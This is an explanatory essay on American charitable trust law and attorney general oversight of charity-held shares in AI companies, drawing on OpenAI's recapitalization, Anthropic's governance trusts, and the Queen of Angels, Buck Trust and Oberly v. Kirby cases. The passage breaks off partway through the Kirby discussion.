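# Charitable trust law and attorney general oversight of foundation-held shares in AI companies

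## Charitable assets, changes of purpose and the attorney general's role

Charitable trust law is the part of American state law that governs property dedicated to a charitable purpose, such as education, care of the sick, relief of poverty or another public benefit. It grew out of the English courts of equity, and every state now has its own version, found in statutes and court decisions. Its central concept is charitable assets, meaning property that the law requires any holder to use for a charitable purpose. The attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, represents the public as the beneficiary of charities and can go to court if the holder uses the property for something else.

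For most of its history this law dealt with hospitals, colleges and bequests, but it now also covers a controlling position in one of the world's largest AI companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation and later added a business in which investors could earn capped profits. In its October 2025 recapitalization, holders of those capped-profit interests exchanged them for shares in a new company, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also received shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

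If a charity owns a large part of an AI company, in practice the attorney general of one or two states usually has the power to make the charity act for its purpose. The company's customers and employees generally do not, and neither do the members of the public the charity exists to serve.

### Why the attorney general speaks for the public

When the directors of a business corporation waste money, the shareholders lose by it, so they have a reason to object, and they can vote the directors out or sue on the company's behalf. A charity has no one in that position. Donors no longer own what they gave. Directors and trustees manage the property but may not take the profits. The beneficiaries are the public, or a class of people so large and shifting (the sick of Los Angeles, for example) that no member has a claim to any particular dollar.

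State law gives the attorney general the job of protecting charitable assets. California's Supreme Court explained the practical reason in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964): hardly anyone will take on the trouble and cost of a lawsuit for a charity's sake, or is in a position to represent the public in one. A later court repeated the passage in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), available on FindLaw. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofit entities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

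It is odd that voters in a state of about a million people elect the lawyer who represents all of humanity. A more serious problem is that the arrangement leaves enforcement to very few people. Because the attorney general holds the public's claim, courts are slow to give others standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim). One dispute in *Musk v. Altman* was whether a donor has standing. An attorney general with other priorities, a small staff or poor information may do nothing, and a decision not to sue is very hard to challenge.

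### Trustees and directors

People often use the term "charitable trust law" even when the charity is not a trust. In a charitable trust, a donor transfers property to trustees, who hold it for a charitable purpose rather than for named persons. The donor sets the terms, usually in a will or deed, and the trustees have only the powers that those terms and the general law give them. A charitable corporation, such as the OpenAI Foundation, is a nonprofit corporation with a charitable purpose. It owns its property and has a board of directors that runs it. Its articles or certificate of incorporation state its purpose, and the board can usually amend them.

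Trustees and directors both owe fiduciary duties of loyalty and care to the charity and its purpose, but courts apply these duties more strictly to trustees. If a trustee buys property from the trust, a court can normally undo the sale without asking whether the price was fair, unless the trust's terms or a court allowed it beforehand. When a director buys property from a charitable corporation, the sale will generally stand if the director disclosed the conflict and disinterested colleagues approved it in good faith, or if the terms were fair to the corporation.

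The duty of care is also stricter for trustees than for corporate directors. A trustee is liable for ordinary imprudence, while a Delaware director is liable only for gross negligence and starts with the benefit of the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information. The difference matters for a charity with a large block of shares in one company, because a court reviews decisions to hold, sell or vote those shares closely when a trustee makes them and much less closely when a board does, provided that the board's members have no personal stake in the outcome.

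The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which ended California's review of OpenAI's recapitalization, applies the corporate version of the duties of loyalty and care, under Delaware law, to the foundation's directors. They owe these duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. Directors of an ordinary company have no comparable duty to public beneficiaries.

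### Cy-près and changes in administration

Charitable purposes can last forever, and many outlast the conditions they were meant to address. The doctrine of cy-près (from the Norman French for "as near as possible") lets a court redirect charitable property to a similar purpose when the original one fails. Suppose a woman leaves shares to maintain a tuberculosis sanatorium in a mountain town, and the sanatorium later has no patients because antibiotics can treat the disease. Her trustees may not decide for themselves to fund something else. They must petition a court, which works through a sequence of questions.

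A court asked to change a charitable trust's purpose first considers whether the purpose has failed, meaning that carrying it out has become impossible, illegal or impracticable. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, and the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute, add "wasteful", for a fund far larger than its purpose can sensibly absorb. A court cannot change the purpose merely because the money would do more good elsewhere. The central question in a contested petition over the Buck Trust in California was how far that limit applies when a bequest of shares grows enormously in value.

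The court then looks for a general charitable intent, asking whether the donor wanted only this sanatorium or wanted more broadly to help people with lung disease. Under the traditional rule, if she wanted only the sanatorium, the gift fails and the property goes back to her heirs. The Uniform Trust Code in effect presumes the broader intent, so heirs seldom win. If the court finds a general intent, it chooses the nearest workable alternative, perhaps a chest clinic in the same county, and approves the change by order. The attorney general takes part throughout, and section 12591 of California's Government Code bars courts from modifying or terminating a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party.

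Trustees can obtain a change in how they administer a trust more easily than a change in its purpose. Under the doctrine of equitable deviation, a court can alter an administrative instruction that has become an obstacle because of circumstances the donor did not foresee. In 1931 a New York court let Joseph Pulitzer's trustees sell the shares of his newspaper company, although his will forbade it, because the papers' losses threatened the trust itself. That was a family trust, but courts apply the same doctrine to charities. An order to keep certain shares forever is normally administrative, but a direction about whom the income must help is a matter of purpose, so changing it requires cy-près.

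When a charity holds shares in order to steer the company, selling them ends that activity, so it is not obvious that the sale changes only the charity's means of pursuing its purpose. The OpenAI Foundation is an example, because its special Class N shares carry the power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors.

Cy-près is an unlikely route for changing OpenAI's purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. It is hard to imagine that purpose becoming impracticable in the legal sense. A change is more likely to come from the board, through an amendment or gradual drift in what the organisation does.

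### Queen of Angels: a purpose that held its assets

The 1977 decision in *Queen of Angels* concerned a board that wanted to put its charity's existing assets to a different, and arguably better, use. Queen of Angels Hospital was a California nonprofit corporation, formed in 1927 and connected with an order of Franciscan Sisters. In 1971 its board agreed to lease the hospital to a commercial operator for 25 years, with two ten-year options. The minimum rent was $800,000 a year, rising to $1 million from the third year. The board meant to spend much of the rent on free clinics for poor people in East and South Central Los Angeles. The attorney general, Evelle Younger, objected that the corporation held its assets mainly to run a hospital. The trial court allowed the lease, and the Court of Appeal reversed.

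The court began with a rule already settled in California that all the assets of a corporation organised solely for charity are held in charitable trust, even if donors attached no conditions to their gifts, because the corporation has declared its purposes. The court therefore had to determine what those purposes were. The articles of incorporation referred to a hospital in the corporation's name, in the first and longest clause, in the provision for training nurses and in the rule on spending revenue, but they did not mention clinics. The court then considered the corporation's conduct. The corporation had run a hospital continuously for 44 years, described itself to the tax authorities as a hospital, and raised money from the public as one.

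The corporation replied that its articles listed several purposes, including "acts of Christian charity," and that medical treatment could take place in a clinic. The court accepted both points but held that they were irrelevant because the corporation could not give up its primary purpose and keep the assets. It could spend some of its money on clinics, as it always had. If it closed the hospital, the assets would pass to the successors named in its articles, beginning with a hospital in Santa Barbara.

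It also did not matter whether clinics were the better use. The court relied on *Holt*, where the trustees of a college of osteopathy had decided to drop the word "osteopathic" and teach mainstream medicine. Nobody argued that mainstream medicine was less worthy, but the California Supreme Court still held that the complaint described a threatened breach of charitable trust. Together, the two cases mean that a board cannot change the purpose of assets the charity already holds by rewriting its statement of purpose. Those assets stay bound to the purpose under which the charity received them unless a court orders otherwise, though the new wording may govern assets it receives later.

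Two smaller rulings in the case concern payments to insiders. The Sisters' order had claimed $16 million for decades of past services, and the board settled by promising $200 a month for every Sister over 70, including those who had never worked at the hospital. That came to $309,600 in the first year. The courts found no reasonable basis for the claim, and the trial court had held that paying the pensions would divert charitable assets. The attorney general lost on the other point. The hospital's lawyer, who also sat on its board, had arranged the lease and was to share in a fee calculated on the rent. The court called his mixture of roles "legal and professional dynamite", but he had disclosed his interest and followed the rules on stepping aside, so the court let the fee stand, though it would probably have treated a trustee more strictly.

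The principle in *Queen of Angels* applies reasonably well to OpenAI. The foundation holds its shares for the purpose stated in its certificate, so a board that preferred some other good cause could not simply switch to it. But the principle is harder to apply to OpenAI's mission than to a hospital. A judge can see whether a building is a hospital, while reasonable people will disagree for years about when an AI company has ceased to benefit all of humanity, and a court will hesitate to substitute its own answer for the board's. *Queen of Angels* is also a California appeal court's decision about a California corporation, so it is at most persuasive authority on the duties of a Delaware board.

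### What each state can do

California has the more elaborate system. Its main statute is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which begins at section 12580 of the Government Code. As the California Attorney General summarised it in the agreement with OpenAI, the Act gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, for seeing that charities comply with their trusts and articles of incorporation, and for protecting the assets they hold. It reaches "foreign" nonprofits, which means those from other states as well as other countries, if they do business or hold assets in California. The agreement names OpenAI's nonprofit as one of them. (The Act also speaks of "public benefit corporations". In California that term means a kind of nonprofit. In Delaware, and everywhere below, it means a for-profit company whose charter also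 commits it to a stated public benefit, which is what OpenAI Group is.)

The Act gives the attorney general some of the powers of a regulator. Charities within its scope must register with the attorney general and file yearly financial reports. Under section 12588, the attorney general can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes and can require people to appear, answer questions under oath and hand over records. Lawsuits to recover charitable property may be filed up to ten years after the wrong.

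Section 5913 of the California Corporations Code separately requires a charitable corporation to notify the attorney general in writing at least 20 days before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets, unless the transaction is in the ordinary course of its activities or the attorney general waives the requirement. Nonprofit hospitals and similar facilities must also obtain the attorney general's consent. For other charities, the section requires only notice, so an attorney general who objects to a deal has about three weeks to negotiate or ask a judge to stop it. The legislature wrote section 5913 for corporations formed in California, and it is uncertain whether it binds a Delaware charity. The California agreement filled this gap by contract, requiring 21 days' notice of certain changes at OpenAI.

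Delaware relies much more on common law, the rules judges have built up through cases. When the Delaware Department of Justice described the attorney general's role in the OpenAI review, it cited only "Delaware law" and no statute. The state has no charity registry like California's, so its attorney general depends on other sources of information. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review of OpenAI in October 2024 in response to news of its plans. Section 284 of the Delaware General Corporation Law directs the attorney general to ask the Court of Chancery, the state's court of equity, to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. Revocation is a drastic measure, more useful as a threat than as a way to correct a board.

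Delaware's main advantage in overseeing OpenAI's nonprofit is that the nonprofit is incorporated there, so Delaware law determines the directors' duties, how the certificate of incorporation can change and what legal effect a board vote has. California has authority because the nonprofit's people, offices and much of its property are there. A charity formed in one state and operating in the other is therefore answerable to both, and neither attorney general can waive the other's claims.

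### What a court can order

Attorneys general have few powers to command a charity directly, so they mostly ask a court to act. Courts have a wide range of equitable remedies. A court can forbid a breach before it happens, as a minority of the college's trustees asked in *Holt*, or refuse to enforce a transaction the board has already approved, as with the Sisters' pensions. It can order the people in charge to account for what they did with the property and repay losses they caused. If charitable property has reached someone who knew of the breach or who paid nothing for the property, the court can order its return. An honest buyer who paid full value can generally keep it.

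Courts can also remove trustees, and in many cases directors, and appoint replacements or a temporary receiver. As a last resort, they can dissolve a charitable corporation and transfer its assets to another charity with a similar purpose. They will not normally run the charity or choose for the board among lawful ways of serving its purpose.

An injunction against a planned share exchange only delays the charity, but undoing the exchange a year later, when investors have paid in billions and employees have sold their stock, may be impossible in practice even if the law permits it. Attorneys general therefore have most of their influence before a transaction closes, and they exercise much of it by negotiating conditions that no judge ever rules on.

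### Which AI shares the law reaches

The clearest charitable assets are the OpenAI Foundation's shares and the voting power that comes with them. OpenAI Group's models, data centres and cash are not charitable assets, because they belong to a for-profit company. Under charity law, an attorney general can reach them only through the foundation's duties as a shareholder.

The company's status as a public benefit corporation does not change this. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance profit against the stated benefit, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. The duty is also loose, and experts in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said that the structure of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, gives it wide leeway to decide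 how to measure its benefit to society.

Shares in AI companies also become charitable assets when their owners donate them to charity. The usual recipients are private foundations, typically funded by one person, family or company, and donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a larger charity. The donor to such a fund recommends grants, but the charity owns the assets. Once the gift is complete, the donor cannot take it back, and the attorney general's powers apply. Federal tax law adds other limits. For example, a private foundation and its insiders generally may not together hold more than 20% of a business's voting stock.

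Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 shows how much turns on the moment of the gift. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sorted the charitable promises around the company, and they differ greatly in legal weight:

- Employees had pledged stock worth an estimated $23 billion, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more. Shares that reach a donor-advised fund are charitable assets, though no rule requires the fund to pay out anything in a given year.
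- The seven founders had promised 80% of their equity, some $112 billion at the offering price. The filing calls these promises voluntary and revocable, so for now an attorney general has nothing to enforce.
- The company had put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion, into its Public Benefit Fund.

That fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, although its name suggests a charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company chose this form over a 501(c)(3), the standard federal category for charities, so that it could move between different forms of giving. The drawback for the public is that shares in the fund remain under the company's control, and charity law applies only when the fund gives something to a charity.

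A charity may own donated shares without controlling how they are voted. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that the contracts Anthropic filed before its listing include two irrevocable proxies under which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes the shares of two charities. Those charities must use the value of their stock for their charitable purposes, and an attorney general can enforce that duty, but they have no say in how the company behaves. The OpenAI Foundation is unusual in having both the value of its shares and the right to vote them.

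### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's own trust is much less closely related to charity law than it looks. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees, with rules meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which exists to elect directors. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust held one Class T share in early October 2026, which gave it the right to fill four of the seven board seats, one of them then vacant. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's filing later that month, confirms that the trust's stock lets it elect a majority of the board.

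Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware purpose trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers on the project, places it under section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, which covers trusts that serve a purpose without being charitable. The trust's purpose mirrors the company's, which is to combine the pursuit of profit with the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The inclusion of profit matters because a charitable trust must have exclusively charitable purposes. The trust also owns very little, since its Class T stock carries only a tiny claim on the company's value.

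According to the lawyers' 2023 account, the trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The attorney general has no role in that scheme. An attorney general who wanted to intervene would first have to persuade a court that the trust is charitable after all, and the profit in its purpose would count heavily against that.

According to Morley and colleagues, a sufficiently large supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe for investors. Finding no such override in the company's certificate, loops concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic made public only with its filing of October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads that filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The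 groups that can enforce the arrangement therefore overlap heavily with those that can change it. By contrast, no vote of OpenAI's investors could release the OpenAI Foundation's shares from their charitable purpose.

Unlike an attorney general, Anthropic's trustees can elect different directors if they think the company is going wrong, without filing a lawsuit or proving a breach.

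## The Buck Trust: a bequest of shares that outgrew its purpose

Beryl Buck, a doctor's widow from Marin County, just north of San Francisco, died in May 1975 and left the residue of her estate (what remains after debts and individual gifts) to charity. The main asset was 69,156 shares of Belridge Oil, a company her father-in-law had helped to found in 1911. She directed that the money go to "providing care for the needy in Marin County" and to other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. She had made five wills since 1961, all of which limited the gift to Marin.

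Belridge shares seldom changed hands, so estimates of the bequest varied. Augsburger, Chang and Meehan (1998), in *The San Francisco Foundation*, put it at $7.6 million. According to *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987), a law professor's account of the later litigation, the tax authorities eventually allowed a deduction of about $11.7 million, or $170 a share. In 1979, with oil prices soaring, Shell bought the company for $3,665 a share, more than 21 times the tax value, and Buck's shares brought in $253 million. By the 1986 trial, the fund had passed $400 million. The trustees had to spend the income in Marin, the second-wealthiest county in the United States, which had about 227,000 residents.

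### The petition to spend money outside Marin

Buck had chosen the San Francisco Foundation to decide on the grants, while her lawyer, John Elliott Cook, and Wells Fargo Bank managed the investments. The foundation is a community foundation, a charity that manages gifts from many donors to benefit one region, in this case five Bay Area counties. It accepted the trust after the sale to Shell, knowing how much money was involved. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, the foundation then had roughly $30 million a year to spend in Marin, and it granted three times as much there as in all the other counties combined. One of the grants the foundation now calls questionable gave $20,000 to a homeowners' association that ran a members-only pool, to hire a swimming coach.

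In December 1980, the attorney general's office, under George Deukmejian, obtained a court order requiring the foundation to report on the trust every year, and it suggested that Marin might at some point reach "charitable surplus or saturation". It also pressed for an independent study of the county's needs. The foundation doubted that anyone could measure such a thing, but in 1983 it hired a consultant to look for an upper limit on useful giving. He concluded that no amount of charity was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs. The foundation did not give the study to the attorney general.

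The San Francisco Foundation could try to loosen the restriction itself or ask a court to do so. Community foundations usually write a "variance power" into their governing documents, which lets them change the purpose of a gift without going to court. The foundation had one, although Cook testified that he had not known of it and would not have recommended the foundation if he had. Using the power required a unanimous vote of the committee that approved grants. In January 1984 four members voted to change the restriction, two voted against and one abstained. The foundation decided that a majority was enough to go to court, and four days later it asked the Marin County Superior Court to apply cy-près.

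The foundation proposed to keep spending all the income in Marin for three more years, and then to spend an unspecified part of it in the other four counties. It argued that the size of the fund, Marin's wealth and the greater needs nearby made the restriction "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient". It did not allege that Marin had run out of charitable needs or that carrying out the will was impossible or illegal. Buck's general charitable intent was not in serious doubt, since her will let a court choose other charities if her stated purposes became impossible to accomplish. The dispute was therefore about the meaning of "impracticable".

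### The trial, the settlement and the ruling

Forty-six charities from outside Marin joined the case on the foundation's side. Marin County, a council of Marin charities, Cook, Wells Fargo and the attorney general opposed the foundation. Marin's side replied that Buck had meant the money for the county, however large the sum, and that if the grants had been inefficient, the foundation's management and conflicts of interest were to blame. The county, Cook and the Marin charities also asked the court to remove the foundation as trustee.

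The foundation's history still lists Attorney General Deukmejian as a supporter because of what his office said in 1980. John Van de Kamp succeeded him in 1983, and at the trial the state argued that the will should stand. The office's lawyers maintained that they had been consistent throughout, but Dale reports that most observers saw a reversal. The trustees had spent three years interpreting the attorney general's remarks as encouragement, although he was not bound by them.

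The foundation had to show that money did more good outside Marin than inside it. Early in the trial, Judge Homer Thompson excluded evidence about needs in other counties. The foundation could still offer evidence that its own grants in Marin had been inefficient, and its staff testified about them. Its lawyers said later that the witnesses had praised the Marin grants and regretted only that the will prevented better ones. But the charities that had received the grants called the foundation's list of inefficient grants a "hit list", and many that had stayed out of the dispute now wanted a new trustee.

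Dale persuasively disputes press reports at the time that the exclusion of evidence defeated the foundation's case. The foundation had been warned in a 1979 internal legal memorandum that no American court had yet applied cy-près as liberally as it would need. To win, it had to persuade an appeal court to change the law, and a clear ruling against it at trial would have given it something to appeal. But by the summer of 1986 its committee's membership had changed, its staff were demoralised and the press had turned hostile. It gave up in July, after nearly six months of trial.

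The San Francisco Foundation dropped its petition and resigned under the settlement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement Reached in Legal Battle Over $420-Million Charitable Trust*. It was to receive $3 million to help it adjust, plus its legal fees, and the other parties promised not to sue its staff or committee members to recover losses. A new body, the Marin Community Foundation, took over the grants in January 1987, and the court appointed a special master to supervise the trust on its behalf. The trust paid lawyers for all sides a total of more than $12 million, about what the shares had been worth when Buck died.

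The 46 outside charities had not agreed to the settlement, so the judge still had to rule on cy-près. On 15 August 1986 he denied the petition in *Estate of Buck*. He held that inefficiency and ineffective philanthropy do not amount to impracticability and are not proper standards for cy-près. He also found as a fact that Buck intended the trust for Marin "irrespective of its value". Nobody appealed, so the ruling is the decision of a single trial judge, which no other court has to follow. Its influence has come from the debate it started.

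Buck had limited where her trustees could spend the money but not who could benefit, so the judge set aside part of the fund for large projects in Marin that would be useful to people everywhere. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck’s $438-Million Fund*, the backers of 21 proposals competed in 1987 to show that their projects would benefit "all humankind". The court chose three: a centre on ageing, an institute on alcohol and other drug problems, and an educational institute. The San Francisco Foundation calls this the court's own version of cy-près. That label seems unfair, because the will as written allowed the projects, but they do undercut the idea that money spent in Marin could only help the people of Marin.

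### Did the surprise justify a change?

John Simon of Yale Law School, who had advised the foundation, made the best argument for its position. He argued that most foundations keep some proportion between the money they have and the range of people they serve. Buck thought she was leaving one county a gift of ordinary size, which would have been in proportion. The takeover made the gift much larger after her death, a "posthumous surprise", and Simon doubted that she would have wanted to be the one great exception to this practice.

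Some evidence suggests that she was less naive about the shares than this implies. Cook said that she and her husband considered the stock their "crown jewel", believed it was worth far more than its quoted price and told him to hold it. Still, thinking that a stock is undervalued is very different from expecting it to rise more than twentyfold, and the judge's finding about her intent required some guesswork too. Dale remarks drily that if intent is a matter of reading documents, future donors need only add a sentence insisting that they mean what they wrote.

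A larger problem with Simon's argument is that it considers the donor's hypothetical wishes too early in the legal analysis. Brody (2004) writes that when courts apply cy-près, they traditionally try to modify the trust as the donor would have wanted had she known of the unforeseen circumstance. Courts normally ask what the donor would have wanted in order to choose a substitute once the original purpose has failed. The foundation in effect wanted to use that question to decide whether the purpose had failed at all. Under that approach, any trustee who could plausibly argue that a dead donor would have changed her mind would have a case.

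Inefficiency is an even looser standard. Nearly every restricted gift is inefficient compared with some other use of the money, and the comparison has no natural stopping place. A dollar may do more good in Oakland than in Marin, and still more in Bangladesh, but the foundation proposed to spend the money only in the region it happened to serve. Atkinson (1993), in *Reforming Cy Pres Reform*, also found "charitable efficiency" an inadequate standard, although he did not favor control by the dead. He would leave the choice to trustees rather than judges. The Buck case is awkward for that proposal. The committee that voted to loosen the restriction in 1984 had changed so much by 1986 that it settled on the opposite terms. If the trustees' wishes had been the law, the purpose of a $400 million fund might have changed twice in two years.

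Two further arguments concern future donors and taxpayers, who were not in court. Defenders of strict rules say that donors will give less if courts rewrite their gifts. Dale knew of no data on this and suggested looking at Britain, which had widened cy-près considerably in 1960. On the other side, the whole bequest was free of federal estate tax, so taxpayers throughout the country helped fund grants in one of its richest counties. It is reasonable to ask why Buck's preference should bind them forever.

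The judge was right on the law as it stood. The San Francisco Foundation had asked him to find that the trust's purpose had failed, but its own director had written in January 1983 that worthwhile requests in Marin exceeded the available income and would do so for at least five years. Having more income than the purpose needed would have been a stronger ground, but the foundation never claimed that it did. In *Estate of Puckett*, a 1980 case about a scholarship trust with such a surplus, a California appeal court cited a leading treatise that treats the surplus as a type of impossibility.

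### The "wasteful" standard

Reformers used the Buck case to argue for a broader test, and the "wasteful" ground in the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* and the Uniform Trust Code dates from the early 2000s. Delaware's cy-près statute also uses the word. Under the *Restatement*, a court may act when applying *all* of the property to the stated purpose would be wasteful, but not merely because another use would be better. The court can then redirect the excess and leave the rest where the donor put it.

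The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a model statute of 2006, extends the same grounds to restricted funds that charitable corporations hold. By 2015 every state but one had adopted it. A charity that asks a court for a change must notify the attorney general, who has a right to be heard, and the court must keep the new use consistent with the charitable purposes in the gift document. The Act also lets a charity alter a restriction on a small, old fund without a court order, as long as it notifies the attorney general first. The suggested limits are less than $25,000 in value and more than 20 years in age.

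Buck's trustees probably would not win today with the case they brought in 1984. They argued that other counties needed the money more, which is the "better use" argument that the *Restatement*'s drafters ruled out. A trustee who documented a long run of grants like the swimming coach's would do better, and might persuade a court to release part of the income. But the trust's later record does not help such a claim. According to the Marin Community Foundation's *Our History*, the trust has given more than $1 billion to charities and public schools in Marin since 1987, and is still worth more than $1 billion. The legal question was whether the county could absorb the money, and it has been able to, but this does not show that the money went where it was most needed.

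It is hard to predict how a judge would apply the newer test. Ryan (2023), in *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine*, finds "great uncertainty" about when the doctrine applies at all, and Tait (2018) quotes a trial judge who could find no case in the jurisdiction defining "impracticable". Some scholars think reform has already gone too far. Lopez (2009), in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*, argues that the Uniform Trust Code favours the public interest too much over the donor's, and that courts should presume a donor's intent was specific rather than general.

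### Shares in AI companies

The Buck problem could easily recur with AI shares given for narrow purposes. Suppose an early employee leaves private stock to fund the music programme of one small school, and the company is worth thirty times as much when it lists. The school's trustees could not start funding hospitals just because the gift had grown. They would have to show a court that spending all of it on music was wasteful, and they might first have to pay for a much better music programme. The San Francisco Foundation now avoids the difficulty by selling donated stock at once whenever it can. But selling early can mean missing large gains. An executor who had sold Belridge at $170 a share would have cost Marin's charities more than $240 million.

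The OpenAI Foundation cannot adopt that policy for its Class N shares without giving up its power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act is also unlikely to help it change what those shares are for, because the Act does not cover assets that a charity holds mainly to carry out its purpose rather than as an investment.

The breadth of OpenAI's purpose is a more basic obstacle. Buck's trustees could at least argue about whether the money exceeded Marin's needs, because Marin has a boundary and a population. Even within that boundary, the San Francisco Foundation's legal adviser warned in the 1979 memorandum, the word "charitable" was too broad for anyone to show that the trustees had fully carried out Buck's intentions. OpenAI's purpose has no such boundary, so the foundation will have more good to do however much its stake gains in value,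 and a court will have trouble finding waste.

This means the directors cannot cite a rise in the share price as a reason to move the money to another cause, and an outside group cannot rely on cy-près to have a judge redirect part of it, say to California's schools. To challenge bad spending or neglect of the foundation's mission, an attorney general would have to prove that the directors breached their fiduciary duties.

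## Oberly v. Kirby: a Delaware foundation and its founding family's company

An attorney general who accuses a charity's directors of breaching their duties normally has to prove it. Delaware reverses that burden when the directors had a personal interest in the deal they approved. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which concerned an exchange of shares between a family foundation and the company the family ran.

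### The exchange and the family quarrel

Fred M. Kirby, who made his money in five-and-dime stores that became part of Woolworth, set up the F. M. Kirby Foundation in 1931 as a Delaware charitable corporation. A small group of "members", who had no financial stake, elected the board of directors that managed it. Kirby's son left the foundation about a million shares of Alleghany Corporation, a former railroad holding company. By 1985 the foundation owned 15% of Alleghany, and those shares made up 80% of the foundation's assets.

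The founder's grandson, also called Fred, was by then chairman of Alleghany and president of the foundation's board. His brother Allan sat on both boards, and their sisters Grace and Ann sat on the foundation's. All four personally owned large blocks of Alleghany stock.

Federal tax law was about to force the foundation to sell. Since 1969 Congress had taxed foundations on large holdings in a single company, to discourage people from using charities to control businesses. Because the Kirby directors held so much Alleghany stock of their own, the foundation had to cut its stake to 2% by 1986. Alleghany was eager to buy because another tax rule let it pay for the foundation's shares with property that had risen in value and owe no tax on the gain. It could use the American Express shares it had received for a subsidiary in 1984.

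Fred considered hiring an investment bank to negotiate for the foundation, but gave the job to its long-time lawyer, Harry Weyher, who had no authority to look for other buyers. Merrill Lynch, acting for Alleghany, wanted a discount because the foundation had to sell, while Weyher wanted a premium because Alleghany would save so much tax. After several weeks they agreed to exchange 1,118,826 Alleghany shares for 2,062,940 American Express shares at market prices. At about $77 a share, the foundation's Alleghany stock was worth some $86 million. All four siblings voted for the exchange as foundation directors.

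The exchange reached court only because the family fell out. Fred had been the foundation's sole member since his father's death in 1973, although its certificate of incorporation required at least three. In 1984 he secretly made his wife and four children members. When his siblings found out two years later, they used their majority on the board to pass a bylaw making the directors the only members. Fred's family, acting as members, then voted the siblings off the board, and the siblings sued.

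Charles Oberly, Delaware's attorney general, joined the case on behalf of the public. He agreed with the siblings that Fred had abused his position, but he accused all of them of breaching their duties by approving the exchange. He asked the court to appoint enough independent directors to end the family's control, and to order an investment bank's opinion so that the new directors could judge the exchange for themselves. He did not ask the court to undo the exchange. The trial judge dismissed every claim, and the Supreme Court affirmed.

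### Why the court chose corporate standards

The court first had to decide whether trust law or corporate law governed the directors. Oberly argued that charitable trusts and charitable corporations exist for the same purpose, so the near-ban on self-dealing by trustees should bind directors too. The court replied that the founder's choice of form matters, because a trust binds its trustees to strict rules, while a founder who creates a corporation gives it the property outright and accepts the "far more flexible and adaptable principles of corporate law". Kirby had chosen a corporation, and the court thought it should respect that choice.

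This reasoning is not entirely convincing. The court admitted that no Delaware court had ruled directly on a deal between a charitable corporation and its directors, so Kirby can hardly have had the rule in mind in 1931. The court did have a precedent in *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1963), which stated the corporate test broadly, but that case concerned one charity's transfer of assets to a similar charity.

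The court also suggested in a footnote that the choice might make little difference in a case of self-dealing. Because the public cannot consent to a trustee's conflict of interest, trustees of a charitable trust would have to prove to a judge that the deal was in the beneficiaries' best interests. The court thought this burden would not differ much from the one it placed on the Kirbys.

The court held that people who control a charitable corporation, unlike those who control an ordinary company, have a "special duty" to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. An action that clearly threatens either is *ultra vires*, meaning outside the corporation's legal powers, and a board vote cannot make it valid.

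### Business judgment and entire fairness

Delaware courts review directors' decisions with different degrees of suspicion. Unless a challenger can rebut the business judgment rule's presumption of good faith and adequate information, a judge will not ask whether the decision was wise. Under entire fairness, the directors lose the presumption and must prove that they dealt fairly and that the price was fair. As Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains, entire fairness applies when directors with actual conflicts of interest leave the board without a disinterested and independent majority. (An intermediate test covers some recurring situations with potential conflicts.)

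In 1991, Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law let a company protect a deal in which its directors had an interest through approval by disinterested directors, approval by the stockholders, or a court's finding that the deal was fair. The court in Oberly held that the section did not directly cover a corporation without stockholders, but it adopted similar standards for charities, under which independent directors or a judge could approve a conflicted deal. It treated the public beneficiaries as the equivalent of stockholders, and the attorney general had to act for them.

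The Kirby foundation had no independent directors to approve the exchange. The siblings argued that they had no conflict because Fred and Allan had stayed away when Alleghany's board voted, and Grace and Ann merely owned Alleghany stock. The court rejected both points. The vote by Alleghany's other directors protected the deal from challenges by Alleghany's stockholders, but Fred and Allan had still voted on the foundation's side, where they could favour the company at the charity's expense. The sisters' stock gave them a reason to favour the company too.

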